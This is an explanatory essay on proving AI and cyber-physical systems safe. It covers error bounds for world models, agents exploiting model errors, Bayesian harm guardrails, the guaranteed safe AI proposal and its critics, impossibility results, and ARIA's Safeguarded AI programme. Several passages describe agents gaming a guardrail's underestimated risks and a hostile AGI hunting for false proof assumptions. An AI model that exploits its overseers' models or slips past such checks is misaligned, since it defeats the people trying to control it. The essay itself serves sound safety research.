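Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn by trial and error, call results of this kind simulation lemmas. The original lemma, from 2002, puts an upper limit on the error in an agent's expected total reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this limit can greatly overstate the error, because it adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 100 per cent. The paper instead tracks the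 overlap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which gives the power of 1 − ε used above.

### When the bound is loose

The bound *H*ε is too crude over long periods. When ε is 10⁻⁵ and *H* is 100,000 steps, it equals 1, which no probability can exceed. The formula 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ gives a bound of 63 per cent for the same values, but after a million steps it gives more than 99.99 per cent and is no longer useful either.

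The bound also counts every error as if it led to failure, but many errors are harmless. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room where a television shows static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the screen terribly, but may be perfect for deciding what a robot in the room should do. Errors can also cancel each other out, or make the model predict worse outcomes than would actually occur.

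Finally, ε is the largest error at any step, even if the system rarely encounters it. Suppose a car's model is off by 0.01 on icy roads and exactly right everywhere else. Over 1,000 steps, *H*ε is 10, which is no limit at all. But if the car spends one step in 1,000 on ice, its average error per step is 0.00001, and adding up the average errors over all 1,000 steps gives a valid bound of 0.01. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) state simulation lemmas that weight the model's errors by how often the agent visits each state.

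In other cases the bound can't be improved. Lobel and Parr describe two systems with the same two states. One stays in the first state forever, and the other has a small fixed chance at each step of leaving it permanently. If the second state means failure, the difference between the systems' probabilities of failure is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. The same is true of the bank if the agent always spends right up to its limit, because a single low quote is then enough to put it over. So engineers who know only ε and *H* can't prove a tighter bound. To do that, they have to find out which errors matter and where they occur.

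### Agents that seek out a model's errors

Averaging over the states that a system visits tightens the bound, but an agent's choices affect which states it visits. Suppose one past payment in 10,000 was in a foreign currency, and the bank's quotes were too low for 10 per cent of those payments and right for all others. On past data, a model that treats every quote as correct then has an average error of 10⁻⁵ per payment, which adds up to 1 per cent over 1,000 payments.

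The company has told the agent to get as much as possible for its money, so the agent compares quotes, and a quote that is too low looks like a bargain. The agent soon learns that foreign suppliers are often cheap and buys from them whenever it can. After 20 foreign payments, the chance that at least one quote was too low is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The agent isn't trying to break the limit and may not know that the quotes are wrong. It chooses the option that a model rates highest, and an option can be rated highest because the model is wrong about it.

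Researchers call this model exploitation. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step that an agent learns to repeat. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, likewise describes an optimiser that tends to exploit errors in situations missing from the model's training data.

Dann and colleagues use a number κ (kappa) to measure how far an agent's behaviour may depart from past data. If the agent reaches no situation more than κ times as often as it occurs in the data, then its average error is at most κ times the average error on the data. The bound becomes

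P(F) ≤ *p* + κ*H*ε,

where ε is now the average error on past data. An agent that buys in the same pattern as before has a κ of 1. One that buys only from foreign suppliers has a κ of 10,000, so its error per payment can rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10 per cent. If the agent can reach a situation that never occurs in the data, no value of κ is large enough and there is no bound. Engineers avoid this problem if they can show that ε holds in every state the agent could reach, but past data alone can't show that.

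One remedy is to look for the errors before the agent does. Dann and colleagues pit the model against an opponent that searches for the behaviour whose outcome the model gets most wrong, then collect more data about that behaviour to improve the model. In their experiments, this reduced the model's errors in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. That is useful for training robots, but it would make little difference to a bound that an agent can worsen by a factor of thousands.

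Another remedy is to keep the agent where the model is reliable. Developers can train several models on the same data and penalise the agent for going where the models disagree. *RENEW* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that although exploitation is essentially unavoidable with imperfect models, in practice it is concentrated where the model's uncertainty is high. However, as *SAFER* notes, the agent gives up any improvement available outside familiar situations. For the purchasing agent that may be acceptable. If the gate refuses foreign payments, the company loses some real bargains, but the known errors in the bank's quotes no longer affect it.

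The environment can also change in response to the agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares model exploitation with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a policy based on an economic model can fail because people change their behaviour once the policy is in force. Suppliers who learn how the purchasing agent compares prices might start to advertise low prices and add charges later, which records from before the agent existed would not show.

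### The worst case over a set of models

Engineers who don't trust a single model can prove that the system is safe in every model in a set. This approach suits Knightian uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't justify any particular probability. A common way to represent the set is an interval Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The interval version gives each probability a range, such as "between 0 and 1 in 50,000". Robust Markov decision processes also allow sets of other shapes.

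To find the worst case, a program works backwards from the last step. Let *f*(*s*, *t*) be the highest possible probability of failure from state *s* with *t* steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 if the system has failed and 0 otherwise. Then

*f*(*s*, *t* + 1) = the largest value of Σ P(*s*′) × *f*(*s*′, *t*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and P may be any set of probabilities within the ranges. In effect, an opponent picks the most harmful probabilities at every step. This is safe but can be too pessimistic, since a real bank's error rate doesn't change each time to suit an opponent.

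The result applies to the real system only if the true model is in the set. By the law of total probability,

P(F) ≤ the worst case in the set + P(the true model is outside the set).

Suppose the company considered every error rate equally likely, then checked 300,000 past payments and found no wrong quotes. The agent will make 1,000 payments of the same kinds, and any low quote breaks the limit. The engineers can choose how wide to make the range.

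| Highest error rate in the set | Worst case over 1,000 payments | Chance that the true rate is higher | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 4.9% | 0.00003% | 4.9% |

Widening the set weakens the theorem, but changes it from one that may well not apply to one that almost certainly does. The best choice here is close to 2 in 100,000.

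The chances in the third column are valid only if future payments resemble past ones. Dann and colleagues object that robust methods often need a set specified in advance, which is not available when a program learns its model from data. Engineers can estimate a set from data, as in this example, but they then have to justify their estimate of the chance that the truth lies outside it. They may be able to do this for a bank with long records, but nobody at Thule could have calculated the chance that the designers had forgotten something in the sky.

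### Averaging over models

A Bayesian gives each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the true one, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data comes in. The overall probability of failure is the weighted average

P(F) = *w*₁ × P(F in model 1) + *w*₂ × P(F in model 2) + …

For the 300,000 payments without a wrong quote, averaging over all possible error rates gives a 0.33 per cent chance of at least one low quote in the next 1,000 payments. This is less than a sixth of the tightest worst-case bound, because the average gives most weight to error rates well below the top of the range.

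The average is the right figure for a buyer who accepts the weights. But it requires a weight for every model, whereas the worst-case method requires only one figure for everything outside the set. The average can also hide a serious warning. If the risk of an action is one in a million under 99 of 100 equally plausible models and 10 per cent under the remaining one, the average is 0.1 per cent. If the remaining model is the true one, the average understates the risk by a factor of 100.

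### The Bayesian harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the risk under the true model, which is unknown. They envision a guardrail that would check each action an AI system proposes and block it if the risk is too high. The idea is part of a larger proposal called guaranteed safe AI.

They call the models theories. Let *w*ᵢ be the current weight of theory *i*, and *h*ᵢ the probability of harm from the proposed action if that theory is true. Let *h*\* be the probability of harm under the true theory, and *π* the weight that the true theory had before any data arrived. Bengio and colleagues show that, for any small number δ,

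*h*\* ≤ the largest value of *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, divided by δ*π*,

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for all actions and at all times.

The bound holds because real-world data rarely lowers the true theory's weight by a large factor. Bengio and colleagues compare one divided by that weight to the price of a share that never rises on average. If the share had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could buy it, sell when it got there, and make a profit on average, which is impossible. So with at least 95 per cent probability, the true theory's weight never falls below a twentieth of *π*. More generally, it stays above δ*π* with probability at least 1 − δ. The true theory's own product, *w*\**h*\*, can't exceed the largest product, so dividing by δ*π* gives the bound.

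A second bound is usually tighter. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. Because the combined weight is never more than 1, the true theory stays on the list with a probability of at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ*π*. When it does, *h*\* is no more than the highest *h*ᵢ on the list.

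Suppose the purchasing agent wants to order a new cleaning fluid, and the guardrail has three theories about it.

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fluid is harmless | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| It irritates the skin | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.000049 |
| It reacts with a descaler already in the cupboard | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |

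The average risk is 0.025 per cent. If δ is 5 per cent and the true theory started with a weight of 1 per cent, then δ*π* is 0.0005 and the first bound is 0.0002 / 0.0005, or 40 per cent. For the second bound, α can be 0.0004. The descaler theory's weight of 0.001 keeps it on the list, so the bound is 20 per cent. A company that tolerates a 1 per cent risk would approve the order if it used the average, but refuse it if it used either bound.

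If the descaler theory is false, refusing is wasteful, and the method will often refuse needlessly. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and learns from the rewards. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 theories about how the rewards worked. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, but with α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average.

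They also tried a guardrail that used the true theory, which no real guardrail would know. It still allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent. A game could last for 25 actions, and 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion. The limit on the risk of each action therefore has to be much lower than the risk a company will accept over a year, for the same reason that ε has to be small when *H* is large.

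The bounds depend on *π*, which is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true, so engineers have to assume a minimum value for it. Including more theories is likely to lower that minimum and increase the number of unlikely theories the guardrail has to account for. Bengio and colleagues prove a version without *π* for independent data from a fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the largest product *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true theory does. However, the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and data isn't independent when an agent's actions affect what it observes.

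Above all, the true theory must be on the list with a weight above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by how well the theory fits the data, so a theory that the engineers left out keeps a weight of zero however much data they collect. If they delete the last row of the table, the second bound falls from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, even though the descaler is still in the cupboard. The worst-case method also relies on the truth being in its set, but its formula includes a term for the chance that it isn't. The average and the harm bound have no such term unless the engineers add one. The experiment couldn't test this assumption, because the true theory was always among the 1,024.

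When the data are independent and none of the theories matches the world, the weights usually settle on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories may not be the best at predicting harm. For example, a set of radar theories that leaves out the moon might fit months of quiet nights almost perfectly, even though none of them could account for an echo from the moon.

Bengio and colleagues list further problems to solve before anyone can use the method in practice. A real guardrail would probably estimate the weights with a neural network, which would make mistakes. The agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would be another case of model exploitation.

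### What papers on cyber-physical systems assume

A world model matters most in cyber-physical systems, where software controls something physical, such as a car, a drone or an insulin pump. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys what proofs about these systems assume, covering 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Forty-three of the papers are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about checking systems while they run.

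They recorded every guarantee in each paper, the assumptions behind it, and any statement about what happens if an assumption fails. They found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, or about four assumptions per paper. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, which they grouped into four categories, and two people coded a sample of 10 to 20 per cent to check that the labels were consistent.

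| Category | Share of labels | What the assumptions concern |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The model's mathematical form, how well it matches the machine, the properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The surroundings, human behaviour, faults and attacks, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | The starting state, the limits of motors and brakes, timing |
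| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | The accuracy of sensors and of the software that interprets them |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 per cent. Li and colleagues expected safety guarantees to depend heavily on what the system can see, but these guarantees rarely came with assumptions about sensors and perception. They suspect that many papers assume accurate sensing without stating it. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though such networks are common in these systems. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in a particular range of states.

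The survey does not measure how often assumptions go unstated or unchecked, which would be hard to do from published papers. Li and colleagues say only that researchers rarely state them in a precise and testable form. A paper may also leave out an assumption for lack of space even though the engineers who built the system checked it. The share for sensing may be low partly because some assumptions about sensors were counted under the broadest label, which covers how a paper represents the system mathematically and accounts for 35.5 per cent of the total.

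Even so, the gap is worrying because the false alarm at Thule came from an assumption in the smallest category, one about what a strong radar echo means. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, says that guarantees for control systems have traditionally applied under normal conditions, and that cameras and neural networks make these systems harder to verify.

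Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on sensor noise, delays and missed detections, and to report how the guarantee changes as those limits vary. One paper in the survey already states such a limit. Its proof assumes that at most a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length, so an engineer can check the assumption against the sensor's records.

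## Whether such proofs can cover advanced AI

Engineers can describe, at least roughly, the surroundings of the systems in that survey. An advanced AI system might write software, plan experiments and negotiate with people, and nobody has a model of everything it could affect. Even so, 17 researchers argued in 2024 that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that formal methods could provide one.

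### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system with three additional components. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

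They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering knowledge later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is stronger evidence for the value of theory in general than for formal proof, since bridge engineers rarely write machine-checkable proofs.

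Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
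| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for a few simple properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 8: a search that shows how much it has not yet covered; 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

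They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8. The purchasing agent's gate reaches level 10 because an engineer can read the proof. The claim that the gate approves at most $1,000 in total payments also holds whatever the bank and suppliers do, which puts the world model at level 5. But the company wants to know that no more than $1,000 leaves its account, and proving that still requires a model of the bank.

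The definition of guaranteed safe AI calls for a world model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such a model by hand for the world economy or for human behaviour. They suggest that AI systems could draft the models for experts to audit. For people, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for every one.

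That approach works for the gate, which enforces its limit no matter what an employee does. The same approach would not prove that a chatbot's advice is harmless, because a person could use almost any advice to cause harm.

### Proof as the only path to control

Two of the 17 had made a stronger claim a year earlier. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They also call it the only path to guaranteed control. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, and one checker they mention has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI search for proofs and rely only on the checker.

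Tegmark and Omohundro's plan uses proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They want chips, drones and laboratory machines to reject any instruction that lacks such a proof. They expect that most powerful programs with such proofs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code.

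No AI can prove a falsehood in a sound logic, but a bug in a particular checker can let one through, as the Lean bugs of 2026 showed. Verified checkers have since made this less of a worry. Something that is impossible in a model may still be possible in the world, as Rowhammer showed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, including sensors and memory, and making any tampering detectable.

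Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that a hostile AGI will very probably find the weaknesses in any system that has no safety proof. This is a good reason to want a proof, but the same AGI would also search for false assumptions behind the proof, which makes those assumptions more important too.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which to derive proofs about the world. Even with the rules, proving what a chemical does to a person would require more detailed data about the starting state of that person's body than anyone could measure.

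Omohundro replied that physicists do know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that the gaps are in extreme conditions such as those in black holes and the early universe. He added that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. Most importantly, he said, engineers can design systems whose safety they can prove, so they don't have to verify whatever systems already exist.

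People can know the laws of physics and still be unable to calculate with them. An exact quantum description of 300 particles with two states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers therefore use approximations and measure quantities such as the strength of steel. A proof about a crane then depends on those measurements, which is acceptable because engineers can test the steel and add a safety margin. Omohundro's answer is convincing for machines, but much less so for their effects on people, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to verify.

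Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, accept part of Dickson's point. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty. The more uncertainty they allow for, the more harmless molecules the verifier will reject.

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which terrorists use an AGI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. To prevent this, they propose design software that produces only designs that are provably safe for humans, and a laboratory machine that does not run without a proof of safety.

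Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a more modest version, in which a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. If engineers define those pathogens by their DNA sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine checks each order against a list and refuses any match. This is feasible now because it requires no model of how a virus harms the human body. But without such a model, the machine would also accept an order for a dangerous sequence that is not on the list, including one that an AI has just invented.

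### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds complains more generally that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why each danger would or wouldn't arise.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee, much as the bound on failure weakened as the model's error per step grew. Second, an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

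The reply about dangerous AI is the weakest. An AI only has to predict that one employee will click on one link to steal money, but the verifier's model has to cover every employee and every link to rule out theft. An AI could therefore predict people well enough to be dangerous even if no one can model them well enough to prove it safe.

The reply about explicit beliefs is correct, but Hatfield-Dodds could accept it, because threat modelling also makes beliefs explicit. The advantage of a formal model is that a machine can check whether the conclusion follows, which helps most when the argument is long and the model is good. At the Thule radar station, a careful list of everything that reflects radio waves would have been more useful than a proof.

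He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to handle, and the results of the 2026 verification competition support him. However, neither plan requires a proof about the weights, because Dalrymple and colleagues can check the network's outputs, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace the network with ordinary code.

He also doubts that explicit software written to replace neural networks will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so a company that used only verified code would fall behind competitors that didn't. Nobody has yet turned a large language model into readable code that works as well. The work on compact proofs suggests that this would be hard, since noise was an obstacle even in tiny transformers.

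Checking outputs avoids this problem but introduces another, because a cautious verifier blocks useful actions along with harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that verification should take less work over time, because researchers can reuse good specifications and tools for each new system, whereas developers have to repeat thorough tests every time. The Signal verification was encouragingly fast, but its specification concerned messages and keys, which are much easier to define than harm.

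Some people hope to avoid the problem by building AI that only gives answers, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks this wouldn't last. A user could turn such a tool into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it for the best next action, pass the answer to a robot, and repeat. Chips that run only proved programs could block this code, but only if every maker of powerful chips took part. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard of this kind, so their plan needs international agreement as well as mathematics.

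Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, and he wants formal verification to be one of several approaches to safety. He objects to presenting it as a substitute for the others.

### What undecidability rules out

Another objection is that computer scientists have already shown such safety proofs to be impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone claims that a program A can do this. An opponent can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code, then runs forever if A outputs "stops" and stops if A outputs "runs forever". A must therefore give a wrong answer about G or no answer at all.

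The same difficulty affects safety. For any program M, someone could build a purchasing agent that first runs M and then spends $5,000. This agent breaks its limit exactly when M stops. A procedure that could decide whether any given agent breaks the limit could therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a similar result for every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

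These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program, but not a proof about a particular program or a procedure that may answer "don't know". If the engineers put the agent that runs M behind the verified gate, they can prove that the combined system never spends more than $1,000, even if nobody ever finds out whether M stops.

Omohundro's point about design therefore answers the undecidability objection well. A company can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. It will sometimes reject a safe program, but it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

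### Three impossibility papers

Recent papers use similar theorems to argue that safety and general intelligence conflict. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they define the two.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

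If A is safe, it can't answer that the program G stops, because that answer would make G run forever. Since A doesn't give that answer, G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never say so. A person can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on its definition of AGI. A system that can't solve one problem doesn't qualify, even if the problem is a puzzle made from the system's own code and the system outperforms people at everything else. In practice, a company would be unlikely to reject a purchasing agent for declining to answer such a puzzle. The person also has an advantage over the system because they can assume that A is safe. The engineers could build that assumption into an improved system, which would solve G but fail on a new puzzle made from its own code.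 Panigrahy and Sharan point out that their definitions are strict and that real systems could rely on more practical ones.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. Hasan considers records of an AI's decisions and proves that, above some level of complexity *n*, no sound formal system can prove the statement

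"this record complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than *n*."

Suppose a system could prove such a statement for a very large *n*. A short program could then search through the system's proofs, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the record it mentions. That program would be a short description of the record, which contradicts the statement.

The argument doesn't depend on the claim about the policy. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that formal systems can't establish high complexity, so they also can't prove that an AI system is both highly complex and compliant with a policy. A company only needs to prove compliance, and the result leaves open whether a formal system can do that.

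Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. A simple policy refutes this. Suppose payments can be anything up to $1,000, and the policy requires the first payment of the day to be below $500. About half of all possible records comply, and most of those are too random to compress, but a verifier only has to read one number to certify any of them. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each decision. This is sensible, but each of those proofs also needs a formal system, so attaching them wouldn't help if Hasan's conclusion were right.

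*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. The paper proves that no procedure can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. It concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have its safety certified permanently, and that such a system is no longer general.

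The theorem applies only to methods of self-modification that turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one. It therefore doesn't cover a method that installs a new version only after checking a proof of its safety. For example, if the purchasing agent adds a new supplier to its list every night while the gate stays the same, its behaviour keeps changing, but one proof by induction covers every version. This agent is not general under the paper's definition, however capable it is.

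Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a simpler supervisor can't reliably oversee an AGI, because it sees only part of the AGI's behaviour. The proof assumes that the supervisor observes the system's responses to a finite number of inputs, as in testing. A proof checker instead reads the program and a proof about it, and the proof can cover every input.

The paper grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether a fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take impossibly long. Melo and colleagues proposed relying on such systems in 2025. Gumbau Mezquita replies that certifying a property for all finite systems at once is still undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But engineers who verify one machine at a time don't need a certificate that covers every finite system.

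None of the three papers shows that a particular advanced AI has no safety proof. In practice, a proof may be too long to find, and researchers may not know how to state what it should prove.

### What happened to the proposal

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has been developing the idea since 2023. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple then led ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped that such a demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

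The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to train specialised models for the programme, because general ones would soon have the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition for that work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple now favoured a verified firewall as the demonstration, which would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control where they communicate over the internet.

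A revised thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The first application is cybersecurity, where there is already some evidence that proofs help. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board.

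Energy, transport and medical devices are to come later, as the tools improve. Ammann suggests that scientific models, such as those of epidemics, may have to be checked for consistency instead of correctness. This is close to the "relative consistency" that Smith recommended in 1985.

Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions." Part of the programme therefore aims to help people audit these, for example by searching for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. People don't have to blindly trust the AI systems that do the work, but the systems' usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, which the thesis lists as an unsolved question.

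In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research into seven areas, and Mathematics for Safe AI became part of one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The change was administrative, and ARIA kept the old area's full remit. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* states that every existing programme continues as planned.

Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has £59 million and is accepting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they have considered, and a separate team will try to break each system.

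The programme has thus moved from proving what an advanced AI will do in the world to using AI to prove things about software, which is the part of the plan that Hatfield-Dodds supports. ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. The change is not an admission that adequate world models are impossible, and the programme still intends to model physical systems. But it has not yet shown that a guarantee of this kind can cover an advanced AI acting freely among people.

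### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. One is whether anyone can build a model of human biology or behaviour that is conservative enough to support a proof and still precise enough to permit useful actions. Another is whether verified code can match neural networks at the tasks they do best. A third is whether the tools will be ready before the dangerous systems are.

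Since 2024, AI systems have become expert at proving theorems, as Omohundro, one of the optimists, expected them to by about 2026. This makes proofs easier to produce, but a theorem prover can't discover what an unfamiliar protein does in the human body. Progress on proofs is therefore weak evidence about whether adequate world models are possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues also agree with Hatfield-Dodds that people should pursue several approaches to safety at once and that a proof is only as good as its world model. They could still disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every probability.

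As an invented example, suppose everyone accepts that a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A proof would rule this out if its world model is right, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is still 10 per cent. The proof therefore reduces the overall risk to 2 per cent. Someone who expects the developer to release the system anyway will want the proof because it cuts the risk to a fifth. Someone who thinks a government could stop the release will compare 2 per cent with the zero risk of not releasing the system, and may worry that the government will allow the release because the system is called "provably safe".

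Suppose a proof reduces the risk a system poses if released from 10 to 2 per cent. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the overall risk falls by the same amount. But if the proof raises the chance of release from 10 to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises from 1 per cent (0.1 × 10) to 1.6 per cent (0.8 × 2). The proof's value therefore depends on how people respond to it, which no theorem about the system can establish.

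## How engineers bound what a proof leaves open

Anyone deciding whether to release a verified system needs to estimate the risk that remains despite the proof. Engineers have made such estimates for aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades. Testing the finished system is the obvious method because it covers the real machine and any unstated assumptions, but it takes far too long for the most critical systems.

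### The limits of testing

A common target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

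Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, and testers have no other evidence about it, its chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

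Butler and Finelli get the same figure another way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies at once can expect to wait 114,155 years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies the wait falls to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

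Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

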